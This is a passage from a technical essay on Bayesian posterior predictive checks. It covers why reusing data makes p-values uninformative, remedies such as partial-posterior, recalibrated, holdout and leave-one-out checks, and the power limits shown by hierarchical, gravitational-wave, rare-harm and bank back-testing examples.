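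Gelman criticises a case in which an analyst observes only ten of 1,000 data points from a normal distribution and uses the skewness of all 1,000 as the test quantity. The analyst simulates the 990 missing values from the fitted model, then compares the completed dataset with replications from the same model. Even if the ten real values are clearly skewed, the simulated values dominate the test quantity, and the p-value will be close to one half. In this case Gelman accepts that the check is essentially useless and that recalibration would repair it. He recommends avoiding realized discrepancies unless they contain very little information filled in from the model.

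Greenland objected to the defence of the first case. If he saw an observation of 500 where the prior implied values within a couple of hundred of zero, he would suspect a recording error, fraud or a mistaken view of the problem. He would want to know about the conflict before combining the data with the prior. Gelman answered that the posterior is still fine for future inferences about the same θ. He added that a model can predict new data well for groups it has already seen and badly for new groups, because only the predictions for new groups depend on the prior.

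This reply identifies the source of the disagreement well. If the prior is a placeholder and the next prediction concerns the same θ, we learn nothing important from the value of 500. If the prior expresses real knowledge, or the model will be used for a new θ, Greenland is right to be alarmed. He proposed that analysts always report the prior or recalibrated check alongside the posterior one. This takes little extra work when the prior is a proper distribution, and it lets readers with different purposes choose the figure they need.

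### What a pass tells an auditor

Because Gelman runs the checks to learn how a model fails, he doesn't treat a failure to reject as acceptance. For an analyst who is improving a model, a check the model passes automatically wastes some effort but does little harm.

An auditor has to decide whether to rely on a model that someone else built, and a pass is often the only result available. A pass counts in the model's favour only if a wrong model would have been less likely to pass. Suppose the auditor initially gives the model an even chance of being adequate. If adequate models pass 95% of the time and inadequate ones 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 83%. If both kinds always pass, it stays at 50%. With four observations and a threshold of 0.05, the check on |x̄| always passes, whether or not the model is adequate.

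In a more realistic case, Bayarri and colleagues simulated grouped data in which the true group means came from a skewed distribution, but the model assumed a normal one. They used the largest group average as the test quantity. With either five or ten groups, the posterior predictive p-value practically never fell to 0.1 or below. A p-value that avoids using the data twice fell to 0.05 or below in 22% of simulations with five groups and 31% with ten. That power is still low, but an auditor could learn something from the check.

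They also analysed deaths after open-heart surgery on children under one year old in 12 English hospitals, using data from the inquiry into the Bristol Royal Infirmary. The model assumed that the hospitals' death rates came from a common distribution, and the test quantity was the highest observed rate. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.23, which most reviewers would have taken as a pass. When the data were not used twice, the p-value was 0.00 to two decimal places. A reviewer who saw only the 0.23 would have had no reason to investigate the hospital with the highest death rate.

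Besides the p-value, the most useful thing for an auditor to ask about is how strongly the test quantity depends on the parameters. The auditor can estimate this without seeing the inference, given a simulator that produces several replicated datasets for each posterior draw of θ. They compare the variance of the test quantity's average between draws with the variance of the test quantity among datasets that share a draw. In large samples, the ratio of the first variance to the second estimates r. If the ratio is near 0, the p-value means roughly what it appears to mean. In the single-observation example with A = 10, the variances are 0.99 and 1, so the auditor would know before looking at the observation that the p-value would be close to one half.

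## Ways to remove the double use of data

If a p-value would be close to one half whatever the data, an auditor needs a different check. Statisticians have proposed three main kinds of remedy: removing the test quantity's influence from the posterior, correcting the p-value afterwards, and judging the model on data not used to fit it. These require different amounts of access to the inference, which matters a great deal to an outside reviewer.

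### Taking the test quantity out of the posterior

In the example with the observations 9, 10, 10 and 11, the model assumed a mean of 0. The large sample mean pushed the estimate of σ up to about 10, and beside so large a σ it no longer looked surprising. Bayarri and Berger's remedy is to fit the model to everything in the data except the test quantity. They call the result the partial posterior:

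p(θ | y without T) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ) / p(T(y) | θ)

The numerator is the ordinary posterior. The denominator is the probability of the observed test quantity at each θ. Dividing by it removes the advantage some values of θ gained by making that quantity probable. The analyst then runs the usual check with draws from the partial posterior.

The division removes the sample mean from the likelihood, so σ depends only on the spread of the four observations around that mean. Its estimate falls from 10 to about 0.8. The standard error of the mean is then about 0.4, which puts the observed mean more than 24 standard errors from 0. The p-value is 0.00015, the same as the t-test's. Bayarri and colleagues show that the two agree for any sample size in this model, so the p-value goes to zero as the evidence grows instead of staying above 0.12.

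Robins and colleagues proved that, in large samples, the partial posterior p-value is uniform under a correct model for every true value of θ. Sometimes it is exactly uniform, for example in a regression with known noise and a flat prior when the test quantity is a weighted sum of the outcomes, unless the weights are a linear combination of the model's own variables. This covers the regression in which a correlation of 0.99 made the ordinary check useless.

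This check is hard to compute because it requires the probability of the test quantity for each θ, which often has no formula, and draws from the partial posterior. Bayarri and colleagues propose drawing candidates from the ordinary posterior and accepting or rejecting them so that the accepted draws follow the partial posterior. This fails when the model and the data are badly incompatible, which is when the check matters most. With the four observations, an ordinary posterior draw of σ has less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of falling below 2, yet the partial posterior puts 92% of its probability there. Bayarri and colleagues therefore shift every candidate by the difference between the best estimates of θ with and without the test quantity.

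Moran, Blei and Ranganath, in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, point out two more drawbacks. The analyst has to repeat the computation for each new test quantity. And if the test quantity contains all the information about θ, none is left for fitting the model, and the method becomes Box's prior predictive check. This happens when the test quantity is the coin's number of heads. Dividing by its probability cancels θ, so the partial posterior is the uniform prior, under which no count is surprising.

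### Recalibrating the p-value

The second remedy keeps the posterior predictive p-value but works out how often a correct model would produce one as small. Hjort and colleagues do this by simulating twice:

1. Compute the posterior predictive p-value for the real data.
2. Draw θ from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
3. Refit the model to the simulated dataset and compute its posterior predictive p-value.
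4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Report the share of simulated datasets whose p-value is no larger than the real one.

If the real data came from the same prior and likelihood as the simulated data, their p-value is equally likely to take any rank among the simulated p-values, so the recalibrated p-value is uniform.

One of their examples shows how much recalibration can change the p-value. The model has ten observations with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean θ, which has a standard normal prior. The discrepancy is the distance between the sample mean and θ. Here the posterior predictive p-value can never exceed 0.515. If the sample mean is 2.1, two standard deviations from its expected value under the prior, the posterior predictive p-value is 0.46, which looks ordinary, while the recalibrated p-value is 0.045.

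That result reflects a conflict with the prior, and the recalibrated value depends on the prior even when the posterior barely does. Hjort and colleagues intend this dependence because they regard the check as a test of the prior and likelihood together. Gelman objected to the same property in the case of y = 500. The recalibration also needs a prior that can generate datasets, which rules out the flat prior used for Newcomb's measurements.

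An analyst with a vague or flat prior can draw the simulated datasets from the posterior predictive distribution instead. Paganin and de Valpine (2023) do this in *Computational methods for fast Bayesian model assessment via calibrated posterior p-values* because an uninformative prior would spread the simulations over values of θ far from any plausible one. The calibration is then approximate, but it is fairly accurate if the p-values have a similar distribution for all values of θ that are plausible under the posterior.

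Either version takes a lot of computation, since every simulated dataset needs its own fit, and a single MCMC run can take hours or days. Paganin and de Valpine use shorter runs, because the analyst only needs to know whether each simulated dataset's p-value is below the real dataset's p-value. An effective sample size of 50 to 200 can be enough for this. They start each run from the θ that generated the dataset, so it needs no burn-in. They suggest beginning with 50 to 100 simulated datasets and adding more only if the answer is unclear.

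A thousand refits of the same length as the original run would take a thousand times as long. If the original run had 10,000 effective draws, a hundred refits with 100 effective draws each would take only about as long as that run. The paper makes the more cautious claim that its methods save one or more orders of magnitude. With 100 simulated datasets, a recalibrated p-value of 0.4 has a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.5, which is precise enough to pass the model. A value of 0.05 has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.09, so the analyst would need more simulations.

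Moran and colleagues argue that a recalibrated check often still can't detect a wrong model, which they consider a more serious problem than miscalibration. They take a normal model with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation, use the sample mean as the test quantity, and generate the data from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with such heavy tails that it has no mean. As the sample grows, the posterior predictive p-value approaches 0.5 for both normal and Cauchy data. The recalibrated p-value is uniform for both, so it rejects the wrong model no more often than the right one.

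In their calculation, the recalibrated value is uniform only because of simulation noise. Every dataset has a p-value of practically 0.5, and recalibration ranks the small random differences between the estimates. This case is extreme, and another test quantity, such as the maximum, would have revealed the misfit to the Cauchy data. But it shows that recalibration can't distinguish datasets with the same original p-value, although it does put p-values on a readable scale, as it did for the sample mean of 2.1.

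### Holding data back

The third remedy is to fit the model to some of the observations and check it on the rest. Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check. The analyst splits the data into y_obs and y_new, computes the posterior from y_obs alone, simulates replicated datasets of the same size as y_new, and computes

p = Pr(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new)

They prove that this p-value is uniform in large samples if the model is correct and the test quantity is approximately normal. The holdout data differ from the model's predictions because of the error in estimating θ from y_obs and the noise in y_new, which are independent. The replicated datasets vary for the same two reasons and by the same amounts, so the holdout data behave like another replication. In an ordinary posterior predictive check, the two errors are not independent.

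Ranganath and Blei's 2019 version of the check averaged over possible new datasets y_new instead of fixing the one observed. Under this version, a correct normal model with an unknown mean would give a p-value of 0.05 or less in only about 0.2% of large datasets. Jiawei Li and Jonathan Huggins showed by simulation that this version was not calibrated, and Moran and colleagues corrected it.

The holdout check easily detects the Cauchy data. The average of many Cauchy observations is as variable as a single one, so the averages of two halves of the data usually differ by far more than the normal model allows. If the model's standard deviation is 1, a two-sided check at 0.05 rejects the model about 74% of the time with ten observations in each half and 91% with a hundred, and this probability approaches 1 as the data grow.

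The holdout check also avoids Gelman's objection to recalibration. Suppose the analyst fits the single-observation model to y = 500 and then observes a second value of 503 from the same θ. The holdout p-value is 0.012 if the prior standard deviation A is 50 and 0.017 if it is 5,000. The prior affects the holdout p-value much less than the recalibrated one. However, the holdout check does not reveal that 500 conflicts with the prior when A is 50, which Greenland wanted to know.

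A holdout check can detect a prior that makes the model's predictions worse. Moran and colleagues simulated a regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, in which the prior limits the size of the estimated coefficients. Under a wide prior, the model fits the noise in its data and predicts new data badly. The posterior predictive p-value stayed near 0.5 however wide the prior was, and neither kind of recalibration helped. The holdout check passed the model under narrow priors and rejected it under wide ones. Box's prior predictive check also rejected it, but only under wider priors than the holdout check needed.

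They found the same pattern in 100,000 articles from the New York Times. Their model treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. Each article has its own mixture, so they split each article in half, estimated the mixture from one half and checked the model against the words in the other. The holdout check began to reject the model at about 200 topics, while the ordinary check never rejected it, even at 1,000.

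However, the check did not reject models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues explain that an overly simple model can pass because it compensates by making vaguer predictions, and real data rarely look extreme compared with those.

In a third experiment, they fitted a linear model to data with curved relationships. The holdout check rejected the model in 63.2% of simulations and the ordinary check in 12.6%. This comparison probably overstates the gain somewhat, because the holdout p-values were not exactly uniform when the data were truly linear. The ordinary p-values clustered around 0.5 in that case, so the holdout check was still clearly better.

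Li and Huggins independently proposed the same method under the name "split predictive check". According to Moran and colleagues, Li and Huggins proved that its power approaches 1 in large samples when the model is moderately or badly wrong. They also proposed a divided version that uses the p-values from several splits.

It is useful to try several splits because the result can depend heavily on where the data are split. Suppose the coin gave seven heads and then three tails, and the analyst fits the model to the first seven tosses. The posterior is Beta(8,1), and the probability that the next three tosses are all tails is 1 in 165, or 0.006. If the analyst fits the model to the first five tosses instead, the probability of two or fewer heads in the last five is 0.061. The analyst must choose the split before looking at the data, because a split placed at the change of grip would exaggerate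 the evidence against the model.

Splitting the data also leaves fewer observations for computing the posterior, which can reduce power, and rules out test quantities that need all the observations together. Moran and colleagues accept that an ordinary check may be more powerful if its test quantity is independent of the parameters, but they prefer the holdout check because that independence is hard to verify.

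### Leaving out one observation at a time

Holding out one observation at a time keeps nearly all the data in each fit. For each observation yᵢ, the analyst fits the model to the others and computes the probability it gives to a value no larger than yᵢ. This probability is called the leave-one-out probability integral transform, or LOO-PIT. If the model is good, these probabilities should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If too many are near 0 and 1, the predictions are too narrow, and if too many are near one half, the predictions are too wide.

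Leaving out the observation being checked makes a large difference when it is an outlier. A normal model with a flat prior on the mean and log σ, fitted to Bayarri and colleagues' ten observations with one value changed to 8, gives a probability of 1.4% to a value of 8 or more. When the same model is fitted to only the other nine observations, that probability falls to about 2 in a million.

Refitting the model without each observation in turn would be slow, so analysts can instead reweight the draws from the full posterior. Each draw of θ gets a weight of 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which removes yᵢ from the likelihood. This gives the partial posterior with a single observation as the test quantity. The weights can be unstable when yᵢ is an outlier, because few of the draws come from the region where the posterior without yᵢ is concentrated. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*,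 recommend smoothing the weights, which makes them more stable and provides a diagnostic for when the reweighting has failed.

Each observation is left out of its own prediction but helps to fit the model that predicts the others, so the transformed values depend on one another. For example, in a normal model with a known standard deviation and a flat prior on the mean, each observation's deviation from the average of the others is proportional to its deviation from the overall average, and these deviations must add up to zero. With ten observations, any two deviations have a correlation of −0.11. A regression with more coefficients imposes more constraints of this kind.

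Tesso and Vehtari prove that the dependence among the transformed values is not negligible in finite samples, grows with the complexity of the model, and vanishes as the data increase. It makes the values look more even than independent uniform values would, so a standard test of uniformity, which assumes independence, rejects bad models too rarely. Gelfand and colleagues had pointed out the dependence in 1992, but analysts had mostly ignored it.

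Tesso and Vehtari's solution relies on each transformed value being approximately uniform on its own, whatever its relation to the others. They compute a separate p-value at each point and then combine the p-values by a method that tolerates dependence. They offer three ways to get the separate p-values:

- Sort the values and compare each with the beta distribution that a value of its rank would follow.
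- Count how many values fall below each point and compare the count with a binomial distribution. This version also handles discrete data.
- Convert each value to a quantile of some continuous reference distribution and compute its tail probability there.

The combination method turns each p-value into tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results and uses the Cauchy distribution to convert the average back to a p-value. Small p-values dominate the average, so p-values of 0.01, 0.4 and 0.7 combine to 0.03. Tesso and Vehtari report that their tests have much more power than tests that assume independence and do at least about as well as other methods that correct for the dependence.

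When data arrive in order, a simpler alternative is to predict each observation from only the earlier ones, as a weather forecaster does. No observation is then used to fit the model that predicts it.

### Checking with all the data

Two methods from 2025 use every observation in the fit and still give at least approximately calibrated results. The first is the uniform parametrization check (Covington and Miller, 2025, *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*). It uses the fact that if θ is drawn from the prior, data are drawn from the likelihood given θ, and a new θ is drawn from the posterior given those data, then the new θ also follows the prior. A posterior draw that would be very unlikely under the prior is therefore evidence against the model.

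Covington and Miller apply this to every part of a model by rewriting its parameters and data as functions of independent uniform numbers, which they call u-values. The analyst takes one posterior draw, computes the u-values it implies, and tests whether they are uniform and independent. If the model is correct, they are exactly uniform and independent for any size of dataset. The analyst repeats the test for many draws from the same MCMC run. These draws all depend on one dataset, so the analyst combines their p-values with the same Cauchy method. In Covington and Miller's experiments, the false alarm rate was close to the chosen threshold for thresholds up to 0.05.

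The method handles the case of y = 500 with A = 100 particularly well. The posterior puts θ close to 499.95, which has an extreme u-value under the prior, about 0.9999997. The observation's u-value depends on its distance from θ, which is ordinary. The analyst can see that the prior conflicts with the data and that the likelihood shows no problem. This gives the warning Greenland wants without rejecting the part of the model that Gelman wants to keep using.

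The separation isn't always clear. Covington and Miller describe a time series model in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus normal noise. If the noise is actually Cauchy, the estimated σ becomes far too large, and the u-value for σ looks extreme even if the prior on σ was reasonable. Still, they find that the strongest departures usually come from the part of the model that is wrong. They also suggest dividing the allowed false alarm rate among successive tests when the analyst revises the model and checks it again.

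The second method keeps the posterior predictive p-value but pairs it with a test quantity that makes it calibrated in large samples. *Asymptotic well-calibration of the posterior predictive p-value under the modified Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Shen, 2025) uses the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted model, multiplied by the square root of the sample size. The analyst re-estimates the parameters on every replicated dataset, so the real data gain no advantage from having been used to fit the model.

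Shen's theorem covers independent, real-valued observations from a sufficiently smooth continuous model. In simulations with gamma-distributed data, the p-values were already close to uniform with ten observations under reasonable priors. Under badly chosen priors, p-values based on posterior mean estimates were too small in small samples, but this effect had largely disappeared by 100 observations. Maximum likelihood estimates, the parameter values that make the data most probable, did not have this problem. They can also save time because the analyst doesn't need a new Bayesian fit for each replicated dataset.

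### Checking generative models

Many generative models describe each observation through hidden variables, such as a few numbers that summarise an image. Developers often fit the model with a simple prior on these variables, then find that draws from the prior produce unrealistic data. A common solution is to keep the fitted model but sample the hidden variables from the aggregated posterior, which is their distribution across real data.

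*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) extends the holdout check to this two-stage procedure by splitting the data three ways. The first part trains the model, the second supplies the distribution of hidden variables, and the third is held out to compare with the simulated output. The paper also gives conditions under which the p-value is calibrated in large samples.

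One test simulated 500 datasets with ten measured variables and two hidden ones, using 5,000 observations for training, 5,000 for the hidden variables and 1,000 for checking. The test quantity was the average of all the measurements. When the hidden variables followed the normal prior, sampling from either the prior or the aggregated posterior gave approximately uniform p-values. When the hidden variables formed two clusters, the model failed the check with samples from the prior, but samples from the aggregated posterior still gave approximately uniform p-values.

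So a model with a wrong prior can pass this check. That is reasonable for a developer who only wants realistic output, but the pass applies to the whole sampling procedure and gives no support to the model's original assumptions about the hidden variables. An overall average is also a crude test quantity, because a model can match it and still be wrong in many other ways.

### What an outsider needs for each method

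Holdout checks suit an outside reviewer best. The analyst fits the model once and hands over a simulator, and the reviewer compares its output with data that the analyst never used. The reviewer may not be able to confirm that the analyst never used the data, so it is safest for the reviewer to keep it until the simulator arrives. If the analyst revises the model after seeing the result, the reviewer needs fresh data for the next check.

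| Method | Are simulated predictions enough? | What else the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial posterior p-value | No | Parameter draws and the probability of the test quantity under each draw, with a new computation for every test quantity |
| Recalibrated p-value | No | The model and a program to refit it to each simulated dataset, often 50 to 1,000 times |
| Holdout or split check | Yes | Data the analyst did not use in the fit; several splits need one fit each |
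| Leave-one-out transforms | No | One refit per observation, or parameter draws with the likelihood of each observation; none of this if the analyst supplies the leave-one-out predictions |
| Uniform parametrization check | No | Parameter draws, the prior and the likelihood |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value | Nearly | The form of the likelihood, to estimate parameters on each replicated dataset |
| Aggregated posterior check | Yes | Data the developer used neither for training nor for the hidden variables |

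## Which errors a check can detect

Calibration limits false alarms, but it doesn't make a check good at finding errors. A p-value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, without using the data, would be perfectly calibrated, but a test that rejects below 0.05 would then reject right and wrong models alike 5% of the time. To find an error, a check needs a test quantity that responds to it and enough data to distinguish that response from chance variation.

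### Choosing the test quantity

A feature that the fit already reproduces, such as the variance of Newcomb's measurements, is a poor test quantity. For this reason, *Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations* (2026), a study of models of merging black holes, advises against using the mean or the standard deviation to check a normal model.

Holding data back does not solve this problem. If an analyst fits a normal distribution to half of a dataset with two peaks, the other half will have nearly the same mean and variance. In large samples, a holdout check on the mean will therefore reject this wrong model only 5% of the time. Moran and colleagues' Cauchy data were an exception because averages of Cauchy data are so variable. The reviewer could detect the two peaks by checking the share of observations near the centre, where the normal model predicts many and the data have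 few.

Covington and Miller point out that there are infinitely many possible test quantities, and choosing among them requires some idea of which errors are likely. Their u-values make the choice easier because the same few tests work for any model. If a time-series model assumes that each value depends only on the one before, dependence between u-values two steps apart suggests that values also depend on earlier ones. Dependence between the u-values and time suggests a trend.

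A test quantity can respond to the right error but be too noisy to show it. In the earlier linear model with 200 parameters and 250 observations, chi-squared was 30 above its expected value, but the check using the realized discrepancy put this only one standard deviation out. *Enhancing the performance of a posterior predictive check* (Berkhof, van Mechelen and Gelman, 2004) reduces the noise by averaging the difference between the replicated and realized discrepancies. For each replicated dataset, the average is over the posterior given both datasets. In the linear model, this cuts the standard deviation of the difference from 30 to 10, so the same excess is three standard deviations out, as in the classical test.

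On data about infant temperament, the method lowered the p-value for a model with a single class of infants from 0.034 to 0.012. A two-class model still passed, with its p-value rising from 0.72 to 0.82. The averaging requires parameter draws and a formula for the discrepancy, so a reviewer who has only simulated datasets cannot use it.

### Totals, slices and many tests

Errors in different parts of the data can cancel out in a total. Suppose a model gives every patient a 10% risk of a complication, but the true risk is 5% for younger patients and 15% for older ones. With 200 patients in each group, the model's expected total is correct. A check for too many complications among all 400 patients, at a threshold of 0.05, rejects the model about 4% of the time. The same check on the 200 older patients rejects it about 68% of the time.

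A reviewer can slice the data in this way without seeing the inference, and can use any recorded variable, including those the model ignores. But each slice adds another test that could raise a false alarm. If a reviewer runs 20 independent, calibrated checks at 0.05, a correct model fails at least one 64% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on one another, but it reduces power. If the older patients are one of 20 groups, the threshold falls to 0.0025 and the power of their check falls from 68% to about 24%. Covington and Miller also suggest the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the rejections. It detects more errors but allows a few false alarms, and it suits tests based on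 separate sets of u-values.

Correcting for multiple tests is harder when the reviewer looks through the data, notices something odd and then tests it. Nobody knows how many other oddities the reviewer would have noticed, so the number of tests to correct for is unknown. The reviewer can avoid this problem by listing the test quantities before seeing the data, or by searching one part of the data and testing on another.

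Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, faced the problem with the data on children's heart surgery. Besides the overall check, they computed a p-value for each of the 12 hospitals by comparing what its own data implied about its death rate with what the other hospitals' data implied. Bristol's p-value rounded to 0.00, and the next lowest was 0.17. They did not correct for the number of hospitals, and warned that correcting could reduce power. Bristol's unrounded p-value could be slightly above the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.004, but it is still far below the others.

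### Errors in the upper level of a hierarchical model

The hospital model is hierarchical. Its lower level gives the probability of each hospital's number of deaths, given that hospital's death rate. Its upper level is the distribution from which the death rates come. The upper level affects the data only through these rates, and when a hospital has many patients, its own data largely determine the estimate of its rate. An error in the upper level may therefore barely change the predictions for the hospitals already in the data.

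One of Bayarri and Castellanos's simulated examples shows this. It has five groups of eight observations, with averages of 1.56, 0.64, 1.98, 0.01 and 6.96 and a known within-group variance of 4. The model assumes that all five true means come from one normal distribution, but the fifth came from another distribution with a higher mean. The test quantity is the largest group average.

1. The best-fitting upper level has a mean of 2.23 and a variance of 5.57. The fifth group has made it much wider.
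2. The estimate of each group's true mean is a weighted average of the group's own average and 2.23. The weight on the group's own average is (8/4)/(8/4 + 1/5.57), or 0.92.
3. The estimate for the fifth group is therefore 6.57, and replicated averages for that group have a standard deviation of 0.98.
4. The observed 6.96 is well within that range, and the p-value is 0.35. Averaging over the uncertainty in the upper level raises it to 0.41.

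These replications keep the same five groups. The analyst could instead draw five new groups from the fitted upper level, which tests that level more directly and gives a p-value of 0.13. *Comment* (2007), a reply published with the paper, identifies this as an approximation to a posterior predictive check that Gelman and colleagues had already recommended for hierarchical models. This check is still weak because the fifth group has widened the distribution used to judge that group. The partial posterior removes that influence and gives a p-value of 0.01.

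The appropriate replication depends on whether the model will predict the existing groups or new ones, a distinction Gelman drew in his reply to Greenland.

Bayarri and Castellanos ran three simulations, each with 1,000 datasets and eight observations per group. One was the simulation with skewed group means described earlier. The table shows how often each check gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in the other two.

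| True distribution of the group means | Number of groups | Same groups replicated | New groups replicated | Partial posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Exponential | 10 | 0% | 6% | 20% |
| Log-normal | 5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 0% | 6% | 42% |

The zeros in the third column occur because using the data twice makes the check conservative. The partial posterior p-value was nearly uniform under a correct model, even with five groups, yet it detected the exponential distribution only 8% of the time. Five noisy averages give little information about the shape of a distribution. More observations per group would make each average more precise but would not increase the number of averages.

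### Black holes with uncertain spins

Gravitational-wave astronomy has the same structure, with added measurement noise. Detectors record signals from merging pairs of black holes, and astronomers infer the properties of each pair and how those properties are distributed across the population. *When models fail* (Romero-Shaw, Thrane and Lasky, 2022) treats a wrong population model as a misspecified prior rather than a misspecified likelihood for the signal or the noise.

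*Gravitational waves carry information beyond effective spin parameters* and its 2026 successor both study the tilt of a black hole's spin relative to the orbit, which is hard to measure.

The cosine of the tilt runs from 1, when the spin points the same way as the orbit, to −1, when it points the opposite way. In the simulations, the true population has peaks at both ends, but the model is a single normal distribution, cut off at −1 and 1 and fitted to 70 mergers.

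The usual check compares the tilts predicted by the model with the tilts inferred for the observed mergers. Each inference uses the fitted population as its prior, so when the measurements are poor, the inferred tilts are almost a copy of the model's predictions, as *Gravitational waves carry information beyond effective spin parameters* (2024) explains. The check clearly showed the misfit when the measurement error in the cosine of the tilt was 0.1, but did not show it at a realistic error of about 0.5.

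*Posterior predictive checks for gravitational-wave populations* tests an alternative that omits the prior. For each merger, it takes the tilt that makes the recorded signal most probable, then compares these values with the same estimates from simulated signals. The test quantity is the share of mergers whose tilt has a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. The p-values below are two-sided, so a value near 0 means misfit in either direction.

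| Measurement noise | Check on inferred tilts | Check on best-fitting tilts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple noise, error 0.5 | 0.144 | below 0.001 |
| Realistic detector noise | above 0.8 | above 0.05 |

With realistic noise, a badly wrong model passed both checks. About 85% of the true population lay in those outer ranges, compared with about 50% under the model. But the noise had scattered the best-fitting tilts, so only about 50% of them lay there too. No test quantity can detect a difference that noise has removed from the data.

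Splitting the data gave the weakest check because each half had only 35 mergers, and the paper advises against it for catalogues of the current size. The paper tested splitting only on inferred tilts, which still depend on the fitted population, so the result is weaker evidence about holdout checks on the recorded data.

More sensitive detectors have since revealed some errors. Checks on a catalogue of 153 mergers indicated that the standard model predicts too many spins pointing exactly opposite to the orbit. The p-value for the smallest cosine was 0.005, based on the 84 newest mergers. The most conspicuous deviation in the plots of best-fitting values involved very small spins, but its p-value was 0.37, so it could easily be chance. The paper recommends using several test quantities and warns against reading meaning into every fluctuation.

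### Rare events

Even with perfect measurements, a check may have too few events to detect an error. Suppose a model puts the risk of some harm at 1 in 10,000 per case, but the true risk is 1 in 1,000. A reviewer observes 3,000 independent cases and counts the harms.

In 3,000 cases, the model predicts 0.3 harms on average. Under the model, the probability of at least one harm is 0.26, so a single harm is no reason to reject it. The probability of at least two is 0.037, which is below 0.05, so two harms are grounds to reject it. If the true rate is ten times the predicted rate, the average is 3, and two or more harms occur with probability 0.80. The reviewer therefore needs about 3,000 cases to detect a tenfold error with 80% power.

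| Model's risk | True risk | Harms needed to reject | Cases needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15 | 91,000 |

The number of cases needed to detect a tenfold error is about three divided by the true risk, so a harm ten times rarer needs ten times as many cases. A hundredfold error takes fewer cases to detect, because one harm is enough. A twofold error takes many more, although it could matter a great deal if the harm is serious.

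Dividing the cases into groups makes this worse. If the reviewer splits the 3,000 cases into ten equal groups and applies the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each group is 0.005, and a group still fails only if it has at least two harms. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 in every group, the probability that at least one group fails is about 31%, compared with 80% for the test on all the cases together.

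A check cannot show that a model underestimates the risk of a harm nobody has observed. Every replicated dataset has at least zero harms, so the p-value for an observed count of zero is 1, whether the model puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. Harmless cases limit the true risk only loosely. A risk of 1 in 1,000 would produce no harms in 3,000 cases about 5% of the time, so the reviewer can rule out only risks above roughly that level. Ruling out a risk of 1 in a million would take about three million harmless cases. The reviewer could instead check the model's predictions of near misses, which are more common, but would then have to assume a link between near misses and the harm.

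### Counting a bank's losses

Banking supervisors use a check of this kind and accept its limits. Under the standards of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks, a bank that uses its own market-risk model must forecast a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Back-testing counts the exceptions, which are the days when the actual loss was larger than forecast, over 250 trading days (about a year). A correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average.

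Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red zone. More exceptions can mean that the bank must hold more capital. If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the probability of each zone:

| Share of days on which the forecast really holds | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
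| 98% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, but still lands in the green zone 44% of the time. If a supervisor initially thought 99% and 98% coverage equally likely, a green result would raise the probability of 99% coverage only to 67%.

A longer record would help. With 1,000 days and a limit of 14 exceptions, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time and a model with 98% coverage about 90%. But collecting that much data takes four years, and the bank may change its model and investments in that time, so the older data might provide little evidence about the current model.

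Counting exceptions also detects only errors in how often losses exceed the forecast. A loss one dollar beyond the forecast counts the same as a loss ten times the forecast, and five exceptions in one week count the same as five spread over the year.

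## Good predictions from faulty inference or a wrong theory

A bank whose losses exceed its forecasts too often may have a poor model of the market, or a good model and a bug in the program that fits it. The number of excess losses does not distinguish the two. Every predictive check has this limitation, because the posterior predictive distribution depends on the prior, the likelihood and the computation. Unless a failure is due to chance, at least one of them is at fault, but the check does not identify which. Passing the check does not show that any of them is correct, because a fault may barely affect the predictions tested, or two faults may cancel out.

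### A posterior that is ten times too narrow

Suppose an analyst estimates the mean μ of a normal distribution with variance 1 from 100 observations, using a flat prior. The correct posterior for μ is normal, centred on the sample average, with a variance of 1/100, or 0.01. The analyst's approximate method gives the right centre but a variance of 0.001.

This is a serious error. The reported 95% interval for μ extends 0.06 on either side of the average instead of 0.20, and it contains the true mean only about 46% of the time. If μ were the benefit of a drug and the average were 0.07, the correct posterior would give a 76% probability that the drug helps, while the reported posterior would give 99%.

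A forecast of one new observation hides the error almost completely. The variance of the forecast is the posterior variance plus the noise of the observation, so it is 1.001 instead of 1.010. The error becomes visible only when the analyst forecasts the average of many new observations:

| New observations in the average | Correct variance | Reported variance | How often a check at 0.05 rejects the reported forecast |
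|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.101 | 6.0% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0011 | 52% |

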